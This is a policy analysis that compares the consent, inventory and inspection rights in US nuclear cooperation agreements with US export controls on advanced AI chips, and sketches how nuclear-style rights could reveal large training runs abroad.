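Tracking exported uranium takes work because it changes form several times, often in different countries. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while many power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent. If an enrichment plant used 5,550 tonnes of natural uranium to make reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent, and the waste contained 0.25 per cent, it would produce about 600 tonnes of enriched uranium and 4,950 tonnes of depleted uranium. If suppliers recorded only the original shipment, they would soon have a poor record of what material existed and where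 it was.

GAO found that Australia and each of its partners compare their records of stocks and transfers every year, a procedure called inventory reconciliation. For example, if Australia's records show 400 tonnes of material in a country and that country reports 380, the missing 20 tonnes may have gone to a processor abroad. Australia can then check whether it agreed to the transfer and whether the second country reports the same 20 tonnes. Reconciliation can therefore reveal a transfer that nobody asked permission for.

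The Australian government also reports to parliament each year on the location and status of all Australian nuclear material. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) manages the country's nuclear cooperation agreements, and its *Annual Report 2024-25* includes appendices on uranium exports and these agreements. Officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that Australia had some of the strictest reporting requirements for its nuclear material.

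The system still relies on the partner governments' figures, and a yearly report may arrive many months after a transfer. But Australia gets a report from each partner even when it suspects nothing, so a missing or inconsistent one stands out.

India shows why a supplier might want such reports in addition to IAEA inspections. *Critical minerals uranium and the rise of energy security diplomacy*, by the law firm Mallesons, says the Australian government responded to proliferation concerns about its administrative arrangement with India for uranium supply by emphasising that India would use the uranium only for civilian energy and under strict IAEA safeguards. India has nuclear weapons, and IAEA safeguards don't cover all of India's facilities. Safeguards at the civilian plants can show whether material there stays in peaceful use. But because the IAEA doesn't sort material by obligation,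 Australia would need information from India to know which plants hold Australian uranium.

### What the United States could locate

The United States has exported material much more dangerous than natural uranium, and in 2011 it knew surprisingly little about where that material was. Between September 2010 and June 2011, GAO read all 27 US nuclear cooperation agreements then in force, analysed records of exports and of inspections abroad, interviewed US and foreign officials, and visited sites in four countries that held US-obligated material. It gave Congress a classified version of its findings in June 2011 and published a summary that September.

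GAO auditors asked several offices in the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a current list of US nuclear material abroad by country and facility. Neither agency provided one. Their shared database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, had records of exports going back to 1950 and of some later transfers between foreign countries. Its staff told GAO that it was an accurate record of exports but should not be used to estimate current stocks. The agencies did not collect data on what happened after delivery, such as how much uranium a reactor had used and how much plutonium it had produced.

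Other offices could not supply the missing information. The Energy Department's Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which brought vulnerable nuclear material back to the United States, told GAO that it wasn't responsible for keeping an inventory of material abroad. A long-time contractor for another office had tried to combine the various lists but couldn't reconcile them.

In 1992 Congress had already given the commission 90 days to report the location of all the highly enriched uranium (HEU, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235) that the United States had exported, and how the recipients had used it. In January 1993 the commission replied that it could not reconcile the American and foreign records in that time, and that a thorough job might take several more months. From the documents behind that reply, GAO worked out that the agencies had verified the location of 1,160 kg out of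 an estimated 17,500 kg, less than 7 per cent. American and foreign estimates matched in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in 8 more the partners did not answer in time. The commission wrote that it was working on the mismatches, but GAO found no sign that anyone had completed the exercise in the following 18 years.

Most of the more than 16,000 kg of HEU may have been in reactors or guarded stores, where it should have been, rather than missing. By 2011, the officials in charge of bringing material back believed that over 10,000 kg was in fuel from special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and that it was adequately protected. But their belief was based on partial records, and Congress had asked for a verified account.

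Much of the problem lies in the agreements themselves. Section 123 doesn't require them to provide for regular reports on the amount, status or location of the material. Except for the agreement with China and three from before 1978, they required the partner to report its inventory, or let the IAEA do so, if the United States asked. But the United States seldom used this right systematically. Officials told GAO that no US law or policy required them to track the material.

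The United States had annual reconciliations with five partners, but only one of these exchanges covered individual facilities. A 2010 Energy Department presentation contrasted a 69-page report for Japan with a one-page report that gave a combined total for the 27 member countries of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Such a total can show that the overall quantity is plausible, but a supplier can't use it to choose a site to visit or to find out which government holds the material.

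Officials said the United States might not have accurate information for the 21 other partners. In a 1995 assessment, the US government expected plants in Europe and Japan to separate 250 tons of US-obligated plutonium from spent fuel over the next 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States would not be able to tell which European countries or facilities had it.

Without an inventory, the United States also couldn't tell whether its partners were asking for consent whenever they should. GAO made this point when defending its recommendations but did not accuse any country of a violation.

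### Visits by permission

Records can show where material should be, but checking how it is guarded requires a visit. Since 1974, teams of US officials have visited foreign facilities to assess their physical security. Most of the agreements allow the two governments to consult about whether the protection is adequate, but GAO found that none of the 27 gave the United States a specific right to verify this on site. The teams needed the host state's permission for each visit.

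Between 1994 and 2010, the agencies made 55 visits. The site met the IAEA's security guidelines on 27 of them and didn't on 21. The results of the other 7 are unknown because the team could not assess the site or the documents were missing. The visits show that a promise to protect the material was often not enough to ensure that a site met the guidelines. They don't give a failure rate for all foreign sites, since the agencies chose where to go partly because of concerns about security.

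The agencies aimed to visit every country with large amounts of weapon-usable US material at least once every five years. The threshold was the guidelines' Category I, which is 2 kg or more of separated plutonium, or 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in HEU that has not been in a reactor. GAO estimated that from 1987 to 2010 the agencies met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. It also identified 12 facilities that had received Category I quantities of US HEU but that no team had ever visited. Sites fell short on 21 visits, and in 13 of those cases the agencies took five years or longer to return.

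Some visits led to improvements. At one site the team recommended fences, sensors, video systems and vehicle barriers, and the country installed them. When the auditors went there, they saw an armed guard, a new 12-foot fence under construction and other upgrades, although the operator did not let them into the building that held the material. Representatives of another site described their American visit as a "tour" and said that nobody had left them written recommendations. The Energy Department objected to that description. In the early 2000s, the supervisor of a research reactor rejected the team's criticisms on the grounds that physical security was a matter of national sovereignty.

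US officials had more success arranging site visits when the host state wanted more nuclear material. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for a licence to receive US HEU and a team then visited the site. In recent years, teams had also inspected two sites before pending exports of low-enriched uranium. A chip exporter might likewise find it easier to get answers while a buyer is waiting for another delivery.

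The United States had not used the stronger rights in its agreements. Officials told GAO that it had never demanded its material back under the return clause, and had never applied fallback safeguards because it had not found a case in which the IAEA couldn't do its work. The 1988 agreement with Japan has an unusually strong version of these safeguards. If either government learns that the IAEA is not applying safeguards as the agreement requires, it can take its own measurements and have access to the places and data needed to account for the material. Such a clause can protect a supplier if international inspections collapse, but it provides no information while they are working normally.

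### Why the agencies thought full tracking was unnecessary

GAO recommended reconciling records with all partners every year, facility by facility for weapon-usable material, and storing the results in a central database. It also wanted the State Department to seek access rights in new agreements. The Energy Department, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally disagreed. They considered comprehensive tracking impractical and unwarranted, mainly because the IAEA was already inspecting the material.

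Their case against precise inventories was strongest for spent fuel. The commission argued that the plutonium in spent fuel posed less of a risk, so that instead of the exact amount, it was enough to know that the fuel had been in a reactor and was now in storage under IAEA safeguards. Spent fuel from power reactors made up a large part of the US-obligated material abroad, so a precise inventory would have taken a lot of work for a modest gain in security. The commission agreed that inventories were very important for HEU and separated plutonium.

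IAEA inspections are a poor substitute for an inventory of those two materials, because inspectors don't track obligations and safeguards aren't designed to assess whether a site's security could prevent theft. When the agencies pointed out that nobody had stolen US nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, GAO replied that reported thefts were a poor measure of success when governments' inventories were incomplete.

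The agencies also worried about reciprocity, since the agreements generally apply in both directions. If the United States asked Australia to report on each facility, Australia would have to cover a few sites, but the United States would have to cover hundreds of American facilities with Australian-obligated material. The commission added that detailed information about HEU and plutonium at American sites was sensitive or classified, and that the United States might have to share it with dozens of countries. GAO accepted this as a serious concern and changed its recommendation to have negotiators consider the effects on US national security.

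The commission also objected to the cost, saying that tracking would require new software, more staff and a long diplomatic effort. GAO answered that the agencies had not done a cost analysis, and that the database staff believed the existing system could already hold the information. GAO hadn't done a full cost-benefit analysis either. The technical expense may have been small, but persuading more than 20 partners to accept new duties might still have been difficult.

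The State Department feared that tougher terms would drive buyers to other suppliers and lead to the loss of American jobs. It also said that a formal right was unnecessary because the teams had received access to every site they had asked to see. GAO replied that many important sites had gone years without a visit or had never had one. Both statements could be true if the teams rarely asked for access.

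### What changed after 2011

The Energy Department completed a first version of an inventory of the HEU in June 2013, and its representatives told GAO that this was in response to the 2011 recommendation. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), an audit of a wider US programme to secure nuclear material, reported that more than 13,000 kg of US-origin HEU was still abroad, including 3,526 kg that had never been in a reactor and 1,771 kg of irradiated material eligible for return. The inventory weakens the claim that tracking was impractical, at least for HEU. Officials also found significant quantities that they might be able to remove or dispose of, but by May 2015 they had not given GAO a detailed list of priorities.

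Accounting for plutonium took longer. Civilian stocks worldwide had grown by 100,000 kg in 15 years to about 310,000 kg, and in 2015 the United States still had no inventory of the separated plutonium subject to its conditions. In 2013 officials had planned to account for all civilian plutonium by the end of 2016. In June 2017 the Energy Department told GAO that it had begun to reconcile its records of US plutonium abroad and that the work would take several years. A supplier that starts its accounts decades after the exports has to reconstruct the transfers, mixing and reprocessing since then.

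Security visits became more systematic after the agencies agreed in 2012 on how to choose sites. By 2015, GAO counted seven countries with Category I quantities of US-origin HEU, and teams had visited all of them since March 2010. Between April 2009 and March 2015, the teams assessed 43 sites, of which 32 met the guidelines at the first visit. GAO also lists 13 that did not, which would bring the total to 45. Either way, the share meeting the guidelines was clearly higher than in the earlier audit.

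But a visit to a country doesn't cover every site in it. GAO found 11 sites with large amounts of US-origin HEU, about 3,600 kg in total, that no US team had visited for at least 20 years. Some governments, including major allies, had refused access or declined to give up vulnerable material. The Energy Department said political difficulties had delayed or prevented some visits, though GAO was not sure the department had asked to see all 11 sites. The State Department's 2011 assurance that teams could go wherever they asked was no longer reliable.

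The basic terms of the agreements hardly changed. According to GAO, by September 2016 the agencies had done nothing to introduce facility-level annual reports for weapon-usable material or to set up the central database. The State Department had not sought access rights because it did not believe partners would accept them, and the new agreements that had come into force since the 2011 audit did not include any. GAO had cited the consultation visits at India's planned reprocessing plants as evidence that partners would sometimes agree to more. But India was getting US consent to reprocess in return, while most existing partners already had their agreements and little reason to reopen them.

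## What does the United States already require over exported AI chips?

The United States' rights over exported AI chips come from its own Export Administration Regulations, so it can add a requirement without the host state's agreement, whereas it has to negotiate its rights over nuclear exports with each host state. The regulations still apply to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States. Depending on the chip, the destination and the customer, a company may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export it, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country.

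Much of this hardware has never been in the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. BIS therefore relies on its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. National Law Review notes that such a chip stays under US control after a foreign company builds it into a server. The nuclear conditions on plutonium from an American reactor are similar. The chip rule covers only hardware, however, and BIS has rescinded a 2025 control on model weights.

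### A licence that depends on who rents the chips

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to companies that use chips remotely. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides or will provide a large amount of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre, so a supplier can't avoid the rule simply by never getting written confirmation. BIS decides each application case by case.

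The threshold is 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would pass the threshold. Four of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each, would also be enough.

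Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under it, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, even though the first company can do about 45 times as much computing.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must add up the capacity it provides to different restricted customers. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another. Neither customer reaches the threshold alone, at about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, but their combined 14.2 million would.

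The rule also covers computing power that benefits a restricted company through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble includes data centre customers elsewhere that train models for a restricted company, help to train them, or provide models to it. The supplier needs no licence under this rule if a British company rents a large cluster to train its own model for British users, but may need one if the company is training the model for a client in China, even if the client never logs in to the data centre. Suppliers and operators therefore have some reason to ask what a customer is computing, but the rule doesn't require anyone to examine the computation.

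There is an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. It applies only if the restricted company uses the computing power exclusively for that purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that systems designed to generate new content don't qualify. BIS will therefore receive some reports about what chips are computing. But the same chips can also train a language model, and the exporter's report doesn't show which the customer is doing.

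### When the chips stay where they are

A data centre can change customers without moving any hardware, so what a supplier knows at the time of sale may soon be out of date. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the operator may then need a licence even if the chips stay with the same company in the same building. The duty applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that took no part in importing them. WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate.

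Under the chip rule, a data centre operator needs permission to sell large amounts of computing power to certain customers. This requirement goes further than the nuclear consent rights, which don't cover the ordinary running of a reactor.

Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Applying by that date is not enough. This part of the rule covers operators that provide a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule doesn't define that term, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably has the 12 million threshold in mind.

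BIS has also reinterpreted its October 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the control has always covered chips in third countries if a restricted company bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. If a data centre with 400 H100s rented 250 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips would total about 4 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but the data centre would still come under this reading of the older control.

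BIS says that companies that violate the 2023 control should report themselves. BIS could learn from these reports about past rentals it never collected records on, but a company has to admit to a violation to file one.

### Two layers of customer checks

BIS relies mostly on companies to identify users. To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, an exporter must obtain information from the data centre about how the data centre checks its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead.

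Suppose a server maker sells to an operator in Japan, which rents the servers to a Dutch software company with a parent in Shanghai. If the operator recorded only the Dutch company's name and address, it would miss the Shanghai parent. The server maker therefore has to ask how the operator investigates its customers' ownership before relying on what the operator says about them. The operator has reason to cooperate because it may not get the servers otherwise.

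A supplier that ships without a licence must also notify the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The notice makes it harder for the recipient to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

These checks produce information about who is using the chips, but BIS doesn't automatically receive it. The exporter keeps the records and must be able to provide them, so BIS may see them only when it reviews a licence application or investigates a company. The United States had a similar right to request inventories from most of its nuclear partners, but seldom used it systematically. The records may also be incomplete. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to change their contracts to learn about their customers'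 customers.

According to National Law Review, the rule's terms also don't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

Since November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, because the United States considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When reviewing an application, BIS officials weigh the effect on national security, the strength of the host state's own export controls, and how well that state works with BIS on enforcement. BIS learns from the application about a planned delivery or transfer before it happens, much as a supplier state does from a request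 to retransfer nuclear material.

Suppliers don't need this licence if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then report the transaction to BIS. The report is due by the first business day of the following month and, according to National Law Review, must include:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
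- the export-control classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

If a supplier delivered sixteen of Nvidia's GB200 racks to an American cloud company in Malaysia in March, it would have to report the delivery at the beginning of April. The racks would contain 1,152 chips with a combined TPP of about 41.5 million. BIS would know the size of the delivery and who received it, and could add it to earlier deliveries.

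The required details don't include serial numbers or what the chips will be used for. The reports also cover transactions, not the chips a data centre holds at a given time. The American database of nuclear exports has the same limit. To check whether all 1,152 chips were still in place a year later, BIS would need an inventory from the operator and probably a visit.

The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the five. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Its possible responses include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export rules. A host state therefore has a reason to help with enforcement even though it has signed no agreement. But the rule doesn't require it to report anything to the United States.

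### Does BIS have the authority?

For years BIS told companies that its rules didn't cover the sale of computing power as a service. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

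The November rule still formally regulates hardware. BIS says that it controls chips according to their end use, and that an operator changes the end use when it starts to serve a restricted customer. But the chips may stay in the same rack with the same owner, while the customer receives only a service. WilmerHale doubts whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's export controls, authorizes every part of the rule.

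BIS's earlier conduct supports that doubt. It had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. The bill has had some support from both parties but has not become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not enact it.

The objection is stronger for chips already abroad than for new shipments. If a supplier knows that a restricted company will use the chips it is about to export, BIS can use its long-standing power to refuse the export of a physical item. For chips already abroad, WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition applies to data centres that have 90 days to get a licence, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

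If a court ruled against BIS on existing chips, the United States would still have some influence over operators that wanted to buy more, because BIS can notify individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to particular people or destinations. This power would matter less to an operator that already had all the chips it wanted.

Agencies also seem to have disagreed over whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in BIS's announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

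### Approving a data centre in advance

Before the November rule, the United States had planned to get more information from data centre operators and host governments. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a programme for pre-approved data centres. Once an operator passed the review, its suppliers could ship chips under a general authorisation instead of getting a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

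The data centre programme, like advance consent for nuclear reprocessing, would have given the supplier state less information from individual requests. A government assurance could make up for part of that loss, because it commits the host state as well as the operator. The programme built on an older one for other goods, under which approved users also agree to let US officials visit.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration made this programme part of a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also introduced the control on model weights that BIS later rescinded. It replaced the programme's single authorisation with two types, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*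 (2025). Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could apply for universal status, which limited where they could place their computing power. Companies from most other countries could apply for national status. Restricted companies couldn't obtain either status.

Checking limits on where a company can place its computing power requires adding up its chips by location, and a licence for a single shipment doesn't provide that total. The authorisations could therefore have helped BIS see how much capacity each large operator had in each region, but they would have been less useful for seeing what the operators' customers did with it.

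The Diffusion Rule relied on notices and certifications for small orders. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. According to JD Supra, the recipient had to sign a certification, and BIS had to receive it within 30 days of the export. The recipient also had to notify BIS when it reached the annual limit. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required a notice to BIS before they left. These records could have shown when a buyer was building a large cluster through several small purchases.

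BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, when it also ended the data centre programme. Nobody therefore knows how accurate the notices would have been, or how many governments would have given the assurances. The older programme for approved users of other goods remains in place.

A draft rule from early 2026 included the idea again, with government assurances and site inspections for large orders. The November rule instead relies mainly on licences and on companies checking each other's customers.

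### Conditions on sales to China and the Gulf

At the same time, the United States has made some direct sales to China easier. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain licences for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, since it has the same TPP as the H100, but the newer B200, at 36,000, does not.

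To qualify for this review, the exporter has to meet several conditions set out in the Federal Register. It may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. It also has to show that the sales won't divert factory capacity from American customers.

The sales cap requires a count of exports, which gives BIS a fairly good idea of how many of these chips China receives through legal channels but doesn't show where in China they are.

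Another condition requires the recipient in China to check its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The buyer therefore monitors access to its own data centre, and the United States depends on the buyer's records to learn whether, for instance, a customer on a US blacklist is renting the chips. Unlike an exporter in the United States, a Chinese buyer may be beyond the practical reach of American investigators. If BIS finds a problem, it can refuse the next licence.

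In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Like physical protection in nuclear agreements, the security requirements can prevent theft without showing the supplier how the owner uses the goods. How much the reporting requirements reveal depends on whether the companies must report only their chips or also their customers and large training runs.

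On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a significant upgrade of the United Arab Emirates' export-control status, citing the country's role as a major defence partner. However, Holland & Knight report that the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips for the Emirates unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities. The rule's summary lists only the five countries in Southeast Asia and South America, so exporters may have to read the detailed provisions closely.

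A seller can get a large buyer to accept more through conditions in an individual licence than through a general rule, much as the United States obtained visits to India's planned reprocessing plants. But those conditions apply only to that buyer, and the operator of another data centre in the same country may have accepted none.

### What host states and inspectors could add

Malaysia plans to collect some of the information that US rules do not require its government to provide. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their power consumption and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip most AI developers use.

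Officials could compare the import figures with suppliers' delivery reports. If American suppliers reported delivering 10,000 chips to Malaysia and the data centres reported importing 8,000, officials could ask about the other 2,000, as the IAEA does when two countries' reports on a nuclear shipment differ.

Power consumption provides a rough check on whether the chips are running. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 95 servers at the threshold of the November rule would need almost a megawatt, plus power for cooling. If a data centre said it was running 95 such servers but used only 200 kilowatts, some of them would have to be idle or somewhere else. But a normal power reading wouldn't reveal the customer or distinguish training from other heavy use.

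The United States would benefit from these figures only if Malaysia shared them. Malaysia has a reason to do so, since BIS considers a country's cooperation on enforcement when it reviews licences for chips going there. Malaysia also has its own interest in preventing smuggling. In October 2025, a US senator praised Malaysian officials for strengthening their controls to keep access to advanced American chips, and urged the Commerce Department to help them examine who really owned the country's new data centre companies (Cotton, 2025).

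Cotton also suggested using Malaysia to test software and firmware that make chips harder to divert. Earlier that year he had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips and require exporters to tell BIS when they learn of a diversion.

BIS can also send officials to check on a foreign company, either before approving a licence or after the goods have arrived. In these end-use checks, officials can confirm that the buyer is a real business, look for the hardware and compare serial numbers. As with American visits to nuclear sites, they generally need the host government's cooperation. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests that officials should test at least some of the machines rather than just read the labels. Even a thorough visit shows only what is there that day, unless the operator also provides records of who has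 used the chips and for what.

### Nuclear rights and the nearest chip rules

The table compares the nuclear rights with the chip rules in force after November 2026. Where there is no close equivalent, it says "none".

| Nuclear right | Nearest chip rule | What the United States can see |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before retransfer | Licences for re-exports and transfers to or within certain countries | Location and recipient, before a lawful move |
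| Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | Licence before a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies | User and amount of computing power, but not necessarily the computation |
| Consent before storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None | Nothing |
| Advance consent for a programme | Pre-approval of certain entities in the United Arab Emirates; the special data centre programme has ended | Identity of the approved companies |
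| Host government's promise of peaceful use | None as a general requirement; suppliers notify recipients of restricted uses | Nothing about actual use |
| Reports on material held abroad | Monthly reports on deliveries to US-owned recipients in five countries | Destination, recipient and quantity at delivery |
| Material accounting and regular stocktakes | None | No current inventory |
| IAEA inspections and supplier visits | BIS end-use checks | Presence of the chips on the day, and possibly records of their users |
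| Physical security | Security conditions on some individual licences | Little about use |
| Rights over material produced with US supplies | Foreign direct product rule for hardware; none for model weights | Nothing about training runs |
| Return of the goods | None | Nothing |
| End to further exports after a violation | Refusal of licences, or new restrictions on a company or country | Only what officials learn when they investigate |

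## Which consent and reporting rights would reveal a training run abroad?

A state that wanted nuclear-style rights over exported chips could require its consent before anyone abroad moves the chips to another site or owner, gives a new customer large-scale access to them, starts a training run above a set size, or transfers the resulting model weights. A company that trained a model on its own chips and kept the weights in the same building would need consent only to start the run.

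No published proposal seems to use Section 123 agreements as its model for chips. Belfield starts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit training runs by FLOP and track chips to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes shared export controls that would in effect require a licence from an international authority. The closest bilateral proposal is Hussain's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (2026), which suggests that the United Arab Emirates accept location trackers and report on its chips from shipment to shipment, and that later deliveries depend on compliance.

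The mapping below is therefore original analysis. It combines the nuclear rights with parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS wrote but never enforced, so the combination is untested.

### Moving chips to another site or owner

This trigger is modeled on the nuclear retransfer right. The operator would declare how many chips it wants to move, their types and serial numbers, their current and new sites, and the new owner if there is one. Under a nuclear agreement, the host government makes the request. If a chip agreement worked the same way, the operator would file with its own government first, and that government would have to vouch for the details.

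BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contained a weaker version of a consent right. Operators with universal status had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, and 180 days before any chips went to a data centre at a new location. They didn't have to wait for approval, but BIS could respond by requiring a licence.

The supplier would know where the chips are and who owns them, so it would also know where a large run is possible. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 16,000 chips for six months. The supplier could rule out every site with far fewer chips, unless the operator had linked several sites.

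But an undeclared run on chips that stay where they are would not show up in the supplier's records, which would list the same chips at the same address before, during and after the run. If the operator moved the chips secretly, the records would be wrong until somebody visited the site or tested the chips' location remotely.

### Giving a new customer large-scale access

Renting out chips resembles a nuclear retransfer because someone new gets to use the goods, even though the chips stay where they are. The November 2026 rule already requires licences for some customers with ties to China and other restricted countries. A consent right modelled on the nuclear one would cover every large customer from any country.

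The operator would declare the customer, its ultimate parent, the amount of computing power, the rental period and the stated purpose. The Diffusion Rule required part of this. Operators with national status had to name their current and potential customers when they applied for it, and then send BIS a list of current customers every six months.

The trigger would work better if it counted chip-hours, since a count of chips leaves out how long the customer uses them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. A threshold of 7 million chip-hours, or about 5,000 chips for 58 days, would catch a customer that split such a run among fewer than ten providers.

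This trigger shows the supplier who is using the chips and hints at what they are computing. It would miss an operator that trains a model itself, because there is no new customer. It would also miss a customer that was approved to run an existing model and later started training a new one, because the supplier's files would show a familiar customer using its usual allotment. An operator could also hide a customer by splitting its work across several small accounts or recording it as the operator's own.

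### Starting a run above a set number of FLOP

Supplier rights over enrichment and reprocessing, the steps that can yield weapons-usable material, are the closest nuclear model. The comparable step in AI is the training run. Before a run, the operator would declare to the supplier the developer, site, number of chips, planned FLOP, start and end dates, and where it will store the weights.

BIS came close to this in its conditions for approved data centre operators. An operator needed BIS's permission to train a model covered by the rule's control on weights anywhere outside the United States and 18 allied countries. It also needed permission to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside those 19 countries. The requirement applied to training "in whole or in part", so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a run between countries.

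Such a rule has to define what counts towards the total. BIS did not restrict inference, and it allowed operators to fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) using up to 25 per cent of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the allowance would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Belfield's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. A developer could also stop a run just below the threshold, call the result a finished model and begin a "new" run from the same weights. The total would therefore have to include computation from the earlier runs that produced those weights.

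Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to define. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. Much of the computation consists of running the model, so an operator might describe it as inference.

To the supplier, an undeclared training run would look like a busy data centre with no application for consent on file. Heavy inference could look much the same, and the supplier could not verify the operator's declaration without technical checks. As with reprocessing, the consent right would still make a violation easier to prove if evidence of a run came from elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate with checks as a violation.

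### Transferring the resulting weights

The "produced through the use of" clause covers plutonium from American reactors. A chip version would cover the weights of models trained on exported chips, and would let the supplier require consent before a developer sends them to another company or country. The developer would declare who will receive the weights, where the recipient will keep them and how it will protect them, as well as how much computation the training took and on which chips.

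BIS wrote such a clause into the Diffusion Rule as a new foreign direct product rule, which in effect treated the data centre as a factory and the model weights as its product. Weights made outside the United States came under US export controls if the "complete plant" that produced them, or a "major component" of that plant, consisted of advanced chips subject to US export rules.

The claim could therefore extend through two stages of production. Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses American technology to make a chip, and a company in Malaysia buys the chip and trains a model with it. The chip is subject to US rules because the factory used American technology, and the model's weights would have been subject to them because the company used that chip for training. The clause made no exception for chips already abroad.

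Mixed hardware is harder to deal with than mixed uranium, which a fuel plant can divide into shares in its accounts. If a developer trains a model on 40,000 American chips and 10,000 Chinese ones, the American chips don't produce a separate 80 per cent of the weights, because all the chips work on the same weights. The supplier therefore has to claim the whole model or none of it. BIS's clause gave no minimum percentage, so the supplier's claim would have depended on whether the American chips were a major component of the data centre.

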